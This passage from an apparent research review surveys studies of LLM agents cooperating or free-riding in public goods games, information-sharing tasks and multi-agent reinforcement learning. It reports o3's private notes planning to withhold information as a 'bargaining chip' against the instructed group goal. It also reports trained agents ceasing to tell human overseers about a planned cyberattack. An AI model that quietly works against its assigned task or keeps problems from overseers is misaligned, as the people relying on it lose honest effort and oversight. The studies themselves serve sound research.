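|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
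| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model. In its written explanations, o1-mini openly argued for giving nothing and living off the rest.

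The three rows for o3-mini show the opposite pattern. As the model put more effort into reasoning, it contributed more, but its payoff fell. At high effort its agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The reason is probably punishment rather than free-riding. Each token an agent spends on punishment takes 3 from the target, and o3-mini at high effort used more punishment relative to reward than any other model.

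The comparison has weaknesses. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while two of the other four came from Meta and DeepSeek, so differences in the companies' training methods may explain part of the gap. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January and March 2025, and by late 2026 all these models were several generations old.

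*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) independently found much the same thing. In its game, four players each decided once whether to keep their money or put it into a project that doubled the total and shared it equally, so a contributor got back half of what it gave. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning counterpart in 2. DeepSeek's contributions fell from 23 to 0 with its reasoning model, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 99 to 93 with extended thinking on.

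Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps, which avoids comparing differently trained models. Its contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The extra steps may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how long it reasoned.

They then mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four that played for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o contributed less in response, and groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for four o1 agents, so replacing every member with a better reasoner left them all worse off. The loss resembles the one in Vacus and Korman's games but has a different cause. The o1 agents could produce no more than the GPT-4o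 agents, so they had no greater incentive to free-ride.

### Newer models complicate the pattern

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Corrupted by Reasoning*, revised the earlier paper's conclusion. It tested six models in four games, including a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models almost always refused to cooperate, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned first. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, refused both with reasoning on and with it off. Only GPT-4o, by then about two years old, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and even it free-rode in about 80% of its public goods choices.

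The gap in cooperation between reasoning models and others had largely disappeared, because the others had stopped cooperating too. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that companies may now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. But a model told to maximise its own points is also following instructions when it keeps its money. Their study was mainly meant to test remedies, such as contracts between agents.

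Newer models are less uniformly selfish when their partner can respond. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. In this two-player game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 adjusted their behaviour mainly to the partner's strategy and reputation. In the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, some models kept cooperating and others consistently refused.

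The same models cooperated almost every time in a second game, where cooperating was also best for the player. The older models in the study, including GPT-4o, did so less reliably, which de Melo and colleagues take as a sign that they understood the games less well. If so, some of the older models' generosity may have been habit rather than a judgement about what would help the group.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably help a group either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports on eleven models playing a game in which agents with unequal power drew on a shared resource that could run out. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 reasoned accurately about the game and made the resource last a long time. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini answered several of the reasoning questions nearly perfectly, but their groups didn't last as long.

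### When helping costs nothing

In a public goods game, an agent has a selfish reason to contribute less. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents in a setting without that reason. Ten agents running the same model worked for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, without charge, and they kept a copy of any piece they sent. A public directory listed who held what, and the instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

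The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever anyone asks for, and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, or 79% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, while the less capable o3-mini completed 103.

A group could perform poorly because its agents didn't help each other or because they did their own part badly. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by automating half of the exchange. In one version, software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks, so a poor result suggests that the agents were unwilling to help. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so a poor result suggests that the agents couldn't ask for the right pieces or submit tasks on time.

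They also tried two remedies without automating anything: an explicit protocol that spelled out the best policy in the prompt, and a $1,000 bonus for each piece an agent sent, a tenth of what a completed task was worth. The table gives the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the 204 that perfect play achieved. The last two columns are calculated from the gains that Yadav and colleagues report.

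| Model | No changes | Requests automated | Help automated | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
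| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash helped when asked but was bad at asking for help, and GPT-4.1-mini was bad at both. When help was guaranteed, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini played almost perfectly, so they were able to do the work. But they did very badly when they only had to answer requests and submit.

o3's private notes support the view that it was unwilling. In 39% of them, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

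The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to cooperate is weaker. When its agents made their own requests, they answered about 95% of the requests they received. Automating the requests cut the model's output from 50% to 17%, which shouldn't happen if the test measured only willingness. Perhaps the steady stream of automatic requests confused the model or changed how it interpreted the task.

The remedies don't match the diagnoses perfectly either. As expected, o3 gained most from the bonus, which nearly tripled its output. But GPT-5-mini, which also seemed unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the bonus. A third change, hiding the other agents' earnings and other public messages, helped most of the weaker groups but cut Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

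Withholding information in this game isn't free-riding in the strict sense. The agent saves no effort, because sending takes none, and it gets no share of what others produce, because its revenue depends only on the tasks it submits. Withholding only works against the goal in its instructions, unless other agents refuse to send anything without getting something in return, in which case it could help as a bargaining tactic. This also explains why such a small bonus could work. It only had to give an otherwise indifferent agent a reason to help, whereas a free-rider would need enough to make up for its effort.

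Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's performance and its general rating by users. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The experiment shows that a capable model can be a poor team member, but not whether capable models usually are. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones had replaced them by late 2026.

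### Effort that the team can't see

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a setting where agents again have to give something up to help each other. Each of two agents has a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that agent has to pay a fee and give up a reward it could have earned on its own work. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team's result is visible but each member's effort isn't, which is the same problem that Babaioff and colleagues' principal faced.

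In the most informative version, a script controls the partner, so the team succeeds if and only if the agent pays to look. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the agent's own work would have earned it 0.35. If the fee is k and the agent receives a share α of the team's gain, looking changes its payoff by

α − 0.35 − k

With a fee of 0.10, looking costs the agent 0.45 and brings the team 1. Looking therefore always benefits the team, but it benefits the agent only if the agent's share is above 45%.

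Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions for each model. These models were much closer to the frontier of late 2026 than those in the earlier studies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the formula almost exactly. It never looked when looking would lose it 0.05, and always did when looking would gain it 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same, looking in none of 405 decisions when it would lose 0.05 and in 404 of 405 when it would gain 0.05.

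Anthropic's models were less selfish. Claude Fable 5 looked in 98% of the decisions where it stood to lose by looking. Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 46% of them, but in only 15% when the loss was just 0.05. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

So models that understand an incentive to free-ride equally well can respond to it in opposite ways. The same model's response can also depend on the set-up. In games where both agents made all their own decisions, Fable 5 looked 56% of the time when looking was free, 6% at a fee of 0.15, and never at 0.40. Its teams failed at every fee.

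### Giving less beside generous partners

Free-riding also depends on what the other members do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, an equal share of 20 each, a disaster may wipe out whatever the players have kept.

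They tested one model from each of five companies, choosing the kind a business might use to run many agents cheaply: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Some were recent in October 2026, but they were not the companies' strongest models, and Qwen and Grok ran without reasoning. When all six players ran the same model, each player contributed about 35 units with Grok and close to 20 with each of the other models.

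Huynh and colleagues then replaced one to five of a model's six agents with Grok agents. As the number of Grok agents rose, most of the other models contributed less. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent playing with five Grok agents gave only 10.5 units. Contributions from Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also fell below 20 units, because they stopped contributing once the pool had reached its target. Qwen's contributions didn't decline.

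We would expect this when efforts are substitutes. Five players who give 35 units each contribute 175, and anything above 120 is wasted, so the group loses nothing when the sixth player holds back. The result shows that agents give less when others give more, but not that this hurts the group. It also doesn't show how agents respond to more capable partners, because Grok was more generous but not better at the game.

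Other mixed groups did do worse. Qwen usually paid 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, whether or not the pool still needed its money. Groups made up entirely of Gemini Flash-Lite agents always reached the target exactly, so a single missing payment of 2 units could put everyone's savings at risk. With one Qwen agent among them, they reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

### When agents crowd a shared resource

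*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) has a title close to this section's question, but it studies competition for a limited resource rather than contributions to shared work. Seven agents share a resource that can serve only C of them at a time, as when seven electric cars share a few charging points. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If no more than C agents try, those that try score a point and those that hold back lose one. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded and the scores are reversed.

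The agents don't know C. Each has a small language model that predicts how many agents will try next. Each also has a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the agent follows or opposes that prediction. The models have between 124 and 410 million parameters and date from 2019 to 2023. Even the largest is less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.3-70B.

Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent tries to use the resource at random, with probability C/7. More sophisticated populations combine different language models, let agents adjust how far they follow the predictions, or let them form factions with similar agents. When C was below about half the number of agents, the sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one. Above that point they did better, and overloads almost disappeared. The crossover came at about the same ratio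 in tests with 11 and 15 agents.

This happens because agents that behave alike tend to act together. A faction of three agents that try to use a resource at once will overload it if it has room for one or two, but not if it has room for five. At C = 1, the population with factions overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, whereas seven agents that each try independently with probability 1/7 would do so only 26% of the time. At C = 5, though, independent agents that each try with probability 5/7 would overload it 36% of the time.

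"Intelligence" in the title therefore means variety, adjustment and factions, not a more capable language model. The simplest population also has an advantage that the title doesn't mention, because its designer has already set the agents to try at the right average rate. However, Johnson cites a companion test in which larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse at the same kind of game.

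The agents here obstruct one another, like the drivers in Braess's paradox, so the designer needs to spread out their attempts or add capacity. This is not free-riding, because no agent produces anything for others to share.

### Is capability itself the cause?

Switching on reasoning in a given model usually has little effect on how much it cooperates, which suggests that better reasoning doesn't by itself make models selfish. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate fell only from 99% to 93% with reasoning on. In the test by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash didn't cooperate with or without reasoning.

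*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides two more comparisons from a study of 25 models in 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended thinking and 39.8% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without it. The large drops in Li and Shirado's main comparison came from separately released reasoning models, which may also have differed in other parts of their training. The main exception is GPT-4o, which cooperated less when prompted to reason step by step.

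Training seems to matter more than capability. In Affonso's games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 38% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's "Flash" models over a similar period. Both series became more capable, so capability can't explain both trends.

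Affonso also found that the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more than those companies' small recent models, which would be the opposite of "more capable, less cooperative". That comparison is less reliable because the strongest models played only against fixed strategies and only once in each condition, while the cheaper models also played one another.

How a game is set up can affect cooperation more than which model plays it. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, but at most 18.5% of the time in any round of Affonso's games. The rate was low even in the first round, before its opponents had done anything, so their behaviour can't explain the gap. Differences in wording or payoffs are a more likely cause. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game, but only about 20% of the time in the one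 by Tewolde and colleagues, who told it to maximise its own points and had it reason before choosing.

Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of stating a goal directly. They removed the risk of disaster from their game, so contributing lost a player money and helped nobody. The table shows how many of their 40 units the agents gave away under each of three prompts.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, with a selfish goal |
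|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The neutral wording, which dropped terms such as "disaster", made little difference. When players were also told that only their own cash mattered, three of the four models that had been contributing gave much less. The original prompt gave the players no goal, so many of them may have assumed they were supposed to pay their share.

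Prompt details that should be irrelevant can also change how much models cooperate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card and found that reversing the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that contributions to a public good fell faster with prompts in Vietnamese than in English.

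Payoffs have a more sensible effect. In the same study, the three models tested cooperated more when the experimenters multiplied the common pool by a larger number, which gives each contributor a bigger return. But public goods remain a hard case. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tried to encourage cooperation by telling models how similar the other players were to them, and this worked least well in the public goods game out of all the problems it tested.

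Capability could still lower contributions indirectly. A model has to understand an incentive to free-ride before it can follow that incentive as exactly as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If a designer tells agents to maximise their own score, or gives each of them too small a share of the team's gains, a better model may find the selfish choice more reliably than the model it replaces. Fable 5 also found the selfish choice, but it nearly always helped in the scripted test.

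## What happens when AI agents learn or are selected without intervention?

The tests of language models above show how a fixed model behaves in a given game. The bottom-up assumption is about systems that run for a long time, so a closer test lets the agents change as they go. They can do this in three ways:

- Imitation: whoever runs an agent copies the set-up of another agent that has earned more.
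- Reinforcement learning: a training program scores the results of an agent's actions and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely.
- Self-revision: the underlying model stays the same, but the agent rewrites the instructions, skills or memories it takes into its next task.

Whether agents learn or are selected, behaviour that scores well spreads. The effect on the group depends largely on whose score counts. An agent scored on its own earnings can gain at the others' expense. Scoring agents only on the team's result prevents this, but an agent may still fail to learn to contribute.

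### Copying the agents that earn most

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people who each use an AI assistant and sometimes switch to one that seems to do better. Three smaller current models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies for three games. Half the prompts used words such as "opportunistic" to request a selfish strategy, and half used words such as "altruistic" to request a collective one. The models then turned their strategies into short programs, so hundreds of agents could play without consulting a model in every round.

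Each game lasts 20 rounds, and agents see only how many of the others cooperated in the round before. The games are:

- Public goods: an agent keeps 1 unit or puts it into a pool. The pool doubles, and everyone gets an equal share.
- Collective risk: an agent keeps 1 unit or gives it up to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group gives, everyone receives 2.
- Common pool: an agent takes a normal or a double helping from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the normal amount, the stock recovers fully. If everyone takes double, nothing is left to regrow.

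These agents had private payoffs, and cooperating usually cost them something in the round when they did it.

After the agents have played four games each, every user looks at one other user chosen at random. The user learns which model the other person has, whether its instructions are selfish or collective, and how much it earned, and may then copy both the model and the instructions. If d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of copying is

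1/(1 + e^(−d))

A user has a 50% chance of copying someone with equal earnings, a 55% chance if that person earned 0.2 more, and a 45% chance if they earned 0.2 less. This bias toward higher earners is slight, but the simulation repeats the step 2,000 times, with a few random changes. The table shows where the population ended up. Efficiency runs from 0%, the worst total the group could get, to 100%, the best.

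| Game | Group size | Users with collective instructions | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, an agent that contributes gives up 1 unit and gets back 2/n, where n is the size of the group, so it loses 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Within any group, the agents that give less earn more, so users copy them. As contributors disappear, everyone earns less, but the remaining contributors still earn the least, so the copying continues.

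Small groups resist the spread of selfish agents partly because their makeup varies more from one group to the next. If half of all users choose collective instructions, on average one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective agents. Those agents do well and other users copy them, even though collective agents earn less than selfish ones in mixed groups. The chance that a group of 64 contains only collective agents is practically zero.

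The formulas of the common-pool game give small groups a second advantage, because an agent in a small group gains less by taking too much. Suppose one agent always takes twice the normal amount while the others always take the normal amount. In a group of four, it earns only 15% more over 20 rounds than it would by taking the same as the others, because it runs down the stock it depends on. In a group of 64, it earns 97% more.

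Imitation could also favour the model that was worse for the group. In a public goods game, the group did fairly well when every agent used one of Gemini's selfish strategies, but almost as badly as possible when every agent used one of GPT's. Yet after imitation in groups of 64, 65% of users had the selfish GPT assistant and 16% had the selfish Gemini one. In small common-pool groups, imitation favoured the better model, and 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with selfish instructions.

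This result comes close to a counterexample to the bottom-up assumption. Each user tries to do better, nobody interferes, and large groups lose most of what they could have earned. But the assistants that spread earn more than their rivals without being able to produce more, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when agents become more capable. The simulated users also consider only payoffs, and the agents can't talk to each other or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

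### Learning from private rewards

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar decline. In Commons Harvest, a computer game for testing cooperation, agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples regrow faster where more are left, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent on this game and then added more, up to seven. Each learned separately to maximise its own points.

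Groups of two to four agents kept the apple patches alive, but groups of five to seven learned to strip them. With more agents, each one bears a smaller share of the future loss from picking an apple now. Picking too much raised the agents' rewards at first, but once they had all learned to do it, they were all worse off.

The private reward seems to be the cause. When each of the seven agents kept 29% of its points and split the rest equally among the others, the groups recovered in all five training runs and picked 540 apples on average, compared with 295 when agents kept 33%. Even the recovered groups picked fewer apples than one agent working alone. If all seven had shared their points equally, each would have earned more if one skilled agent had done the picking while the others waited in a corner.

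Private rewards did no such damage in another game, where five agents ate different kinds of mushrooms. One kind rewarded only the agent that ate it, while another gave everyone a share. Eating either kind made more of it grow. Eating the shared kind therefore benefited even a selfish agent, because the others later ate more of it too. Agents that had started alone and gained companions gradually learned this. Agents that started in a full group mostly ate the selfish kind and got little reward. Sharing rewards didn't improve the total, because eating the shared kind was already in each agent's long-term interest.

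### Lazy agents

A designer can remove the motive to free-ride by replacing private rewards with a shared one based only on what the team achieves, but agents may still learn to do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned to do something useful, another agent's clumsy attempts to help can lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to stop trying.

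Suppose one agent scores 1 point a round while its partner tries things at random. One attempt in ten works and adds 2 points. The other nine get in the first agent's way and cost it 10% of its score. On average an attempt changes the team's score by

0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.11

so training encourages the partner to keep trying. Now suppose the first agent improves until it scores 8 points a round. The average effect of an attempt becomes

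0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.52

and training teaches the partner to keep still. It never gets good enough to add its 2 points every round.

One agent's improvement has made its partner contribute less, as can also happen when only one agent needs to succeed. But this partner saves no effort by staying idle, and it has no private goal. It would gain from becoming competent, because it shares the reward. The pair is therefore not at an equilibrium, and the partner stays idle because it hasn't found the better behaviour.

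Sunehag and colleagues addressed this with a network that learns to divide the predicted value of the team's situation into a part for each agent, so that each can learn from its own part. Teams trained this way did better across a range of tasks.

The problem has also appeared in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. The two agents take turns, run on the same model and learn only from whether the final answer is right.

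After training, the second agent often wrote nothing or just repeated what the planner had said. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model and checked how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the planner dominated afterwards.

The team's score on 500 maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems. This is too small to show that laziness hurt the team, but the training did not improve its score. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers raised the score to 75.6%.

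Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the training formula, which divides an attempt's effect by its number of turns. If one attempt reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn in the shorter attempt gets twice as much reinforcement, if the turns are otherwise alike. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured them. The researchers add that short attempts are also penalised less when they fail, but the formula implies that they are penalised more. Each turn in a failed two-turn attempt would be discouraged twice as strongly as each turn in a failed four-turn attempt.

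Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. The full remedy also rewarded messages that influenced later steps and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. It raised the score to 78.4%. Other shared-reward methods may have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding.

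A badly chosen reward can also make agents do too much. In one experiment from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents searched a set of documents for pairs of contradictory statements, and the group submitted every pair that any agent reported. The table shows the group's F1 score, which is high only if the group finds many of the real contradictions and reports few false ones.

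| What training rewarded | Four agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Each agent's own success | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| The team's result, shared by all | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Each agent's contribution to the team's result | 15.9% | 20.1% |

Training each of eight agents for its own success roughly halved the group's score. The agents learned to report more pairs, including ones they had little confidence in. Reporting another pair raises the group's expected F1 score only if the pair's chance of being right is more than half the current score. If the group's score is 20%, the pair must be more than 10% likely to be right. Training for individual success doesn't reward agents for keeping to that threshold.

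The shared reward also made agents report too much, because an agent that added false claims received the same reward as its careful teammates. The last row uses a method related to the difference reward, which is based on what the group would lose without the agent. This method did best in both groups, but with eight agents it beat no training by less than a point.

### One reward for a whole company of agents

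The largest of these shared-reward tests gives more encouraging results. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run a small organisation. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who talk on a message board and share files. All of them use the same model and receive the same reward, which depends on what the organisation achieves before a deadline. No agent has a private goal or loses reward for the effort it spends.

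With training, the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The organisation's average score on 16 tests it had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This happened even though nothing in the training estimates what each agent contributed, which might be expected to produce many lazy agents. The deadline may have helped, since an idle specialist wasted time the organisation needed.

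The researchers also saved copies of the model during training and had them play games in which agents did have private payoffs. In a public goods game, agents contributed about half of their money at step 50 of training and 81% at step 100. Contributions fell to 31% by step 150, then recovered to just over half by step 200, the end of training. Agents from every saved copy began generously, but in the later copies contributions often fell as the game went on. When agents could punish one another, they contributed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

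Contributions collapsed halfway through and ended about where they had been at step 50, so they didn't fall steadily as the organisation improved. It is unclear why they collapsed, since training had never rewarded an agent for free-riding.

Another game showed a steadier decline. Eight agents each chose between a guaranteed small prize and a larger one that they would get only if at least six of them chose it. The share who tried for the larger prize fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning became longer and more cautious, but no more selfish. They increasingly argued that they couldn't rely on the others. Trying for the larger prize is worthwhile only if enough others do too, so a loss of trust can do as much damage as free-riding in this game.

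Other tests gave better results. Agents in a fishing game never exhausted the stock, and in a game between two teams they spent far less on harming their rivals. But agents also became less likely to tell human overseers about a problem. In one scenario, other agents were planning a cyberattack. The share of runs in which agents reported this to the people in charge fell from 77% to zero, although the agents still refused to join in. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because agents had never been rewarded for looking beyond their own organisation.

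These results come from one training run. The researchers didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so something other than the shared reward may have changed the agents' behaviour.

### When the others should step back

Idle agents aren't always wasted. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026), teams of agents revised themselves between tasks. Depending on the method, agents rewrote their own instructions, received an updated guide to their job, or built up a memory of what had worked. Teams could also change their roles and rules. The models' weights stayed fixed.

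Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of organising the teams. With no rules for how members should depend on one another, revision raised the score by more than 4.3 points in only 4 of 27 cases and lowered it in 11. So agents that tried to improve themselves usually brought the team little benefit. In 24 of the 27 cases, at least one of three other arrangements did better than having no such rules. But this comparison favours the alternatives because it picks the best of three after the results are known, especially since the researchers ran each revision process only once.

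Idleness was most clearly useful in teams of equally strong agents that had to understand and change large programs. In the table, "chair decides" means one agent controlled all changes to the team.

| Who worked | Agents active per task | Calls to the model | Ran out of time | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone, before revision | 1.00 | 24 | 12.8% | 73.1% |
| Team, before revision | 3.20 | 73 | 23.2% | 63.0% |
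| Team with revised job guides, no set arrangement | 1.40 | 27 | 12.8% | 76.8% |
| Team with revised job guides, chair decides | 1.00 | 18 | 4.4% | 87.2% |
| Team with revised memories, chair decides | 1.17 | 29 | 11.8% | 56.2% |

At first, the team did worse than one of its members would have alone, because the agents had to wait for each other when they split the work. With revised job guides and a chair in control, one agent ended up doing everything, and the score rose by 24 points. The others weren't exploiting that agent, because they had no private payoff, and the chair had removed the developer from the team and written a rule that the planner should do the work itself.

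The team in the last row also left nearly all the work to one agent, but it solved fewer tasks than before. So having most agents step back is not enough by itself to improve a team, and the number of active members alone doesn't distinguish these two teams.

In the successful team, the agent left working also beat an identical agent that had revised its job guide alone. The solo agent solved 74.4% of the tasks. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the remaining agent had learned from its teammates before they dropped out. The team and the solo agent each went through only one revision process, so luck could explain part of the difference. Tasks also had a 15-minute limit and ran on servers shared by several teams, which may have made additional agents look less useful than they are.

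Extra members did help when they removed a bottleneck. When weaker agents read the program's files for a stronger one, the team solved 80.5% of the tasks before any revision, compared with 73.1% for the strong agent alone, and ran out of time less than half as often.

### Teams that organise themselves

Some teams do well when agents choose their own jobs. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four ways of dividing work in more than 20,000 runs. In the most successful, agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the previous agents had finished before picking a role or sitting out. Another language model scored the quality of the results. Teams of 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.875 out of 1 with this method, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned the roles.

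In a smaller test, agents with complete freedom, which all chose their roles at once, scored lowest at 0.503, compared with 0.640 for agents with a coordinator and 0.724 for agents that worked in a set order. Several of the free agents took the same role because they couldn't see one another's choices. The best system still depended on a designer, who had set the order and made finished work visible.

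These agents had no private goals, and effort didn't count against them, so they gained nothing by sitting out. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 added cost but left quality unchanged, even though about 45% of agents in the larger groups were idle.

The benefit of letting agents choose their own roles may depend on their ability. In a separate comparison, this freedom raised quality slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered it for GLM-5, a weaker model, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation works only above a certain level of capability. But GLM-5 also did better when agents worked in sequence than under a coordinator, so a weaker model may just need a clearer procedure. The tasks were artificial. Agents in the best system also didn't learn between tasks, so the study compares ways of organising a team rather than how a team changes over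 time.

Teams can also learn how to organise themselves. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave a team of three different models 15 maths problems to practise on. One member studied records of the team's discussions and proposed new procedures, such as rules for who should speak when and who should check the result. The researchers kept the set of procedures that together solved the most practice problems, then tested the team on new problems.

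Across five sets of maths and physics problems, the team answered 66.7% correctly. Its strongest member answered 48.8% correctly alone, and 58.7% when given about as much computing as the whole team used. Picking the correct answer whenever any member had found it alone would have scored only 59.0%, so the team must have reached some answers that no member had found alone. On one problem, one model had the key idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and a third checked the result.

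The members, who all worked towards the same answer, became better at combining their work but no more able individually. This helped most on problems where a correct argument was easy to recognise. A second team made at least one correct attempt on 87.9% of its science and logic questions, but chose a correct final answer on only 72.8%.

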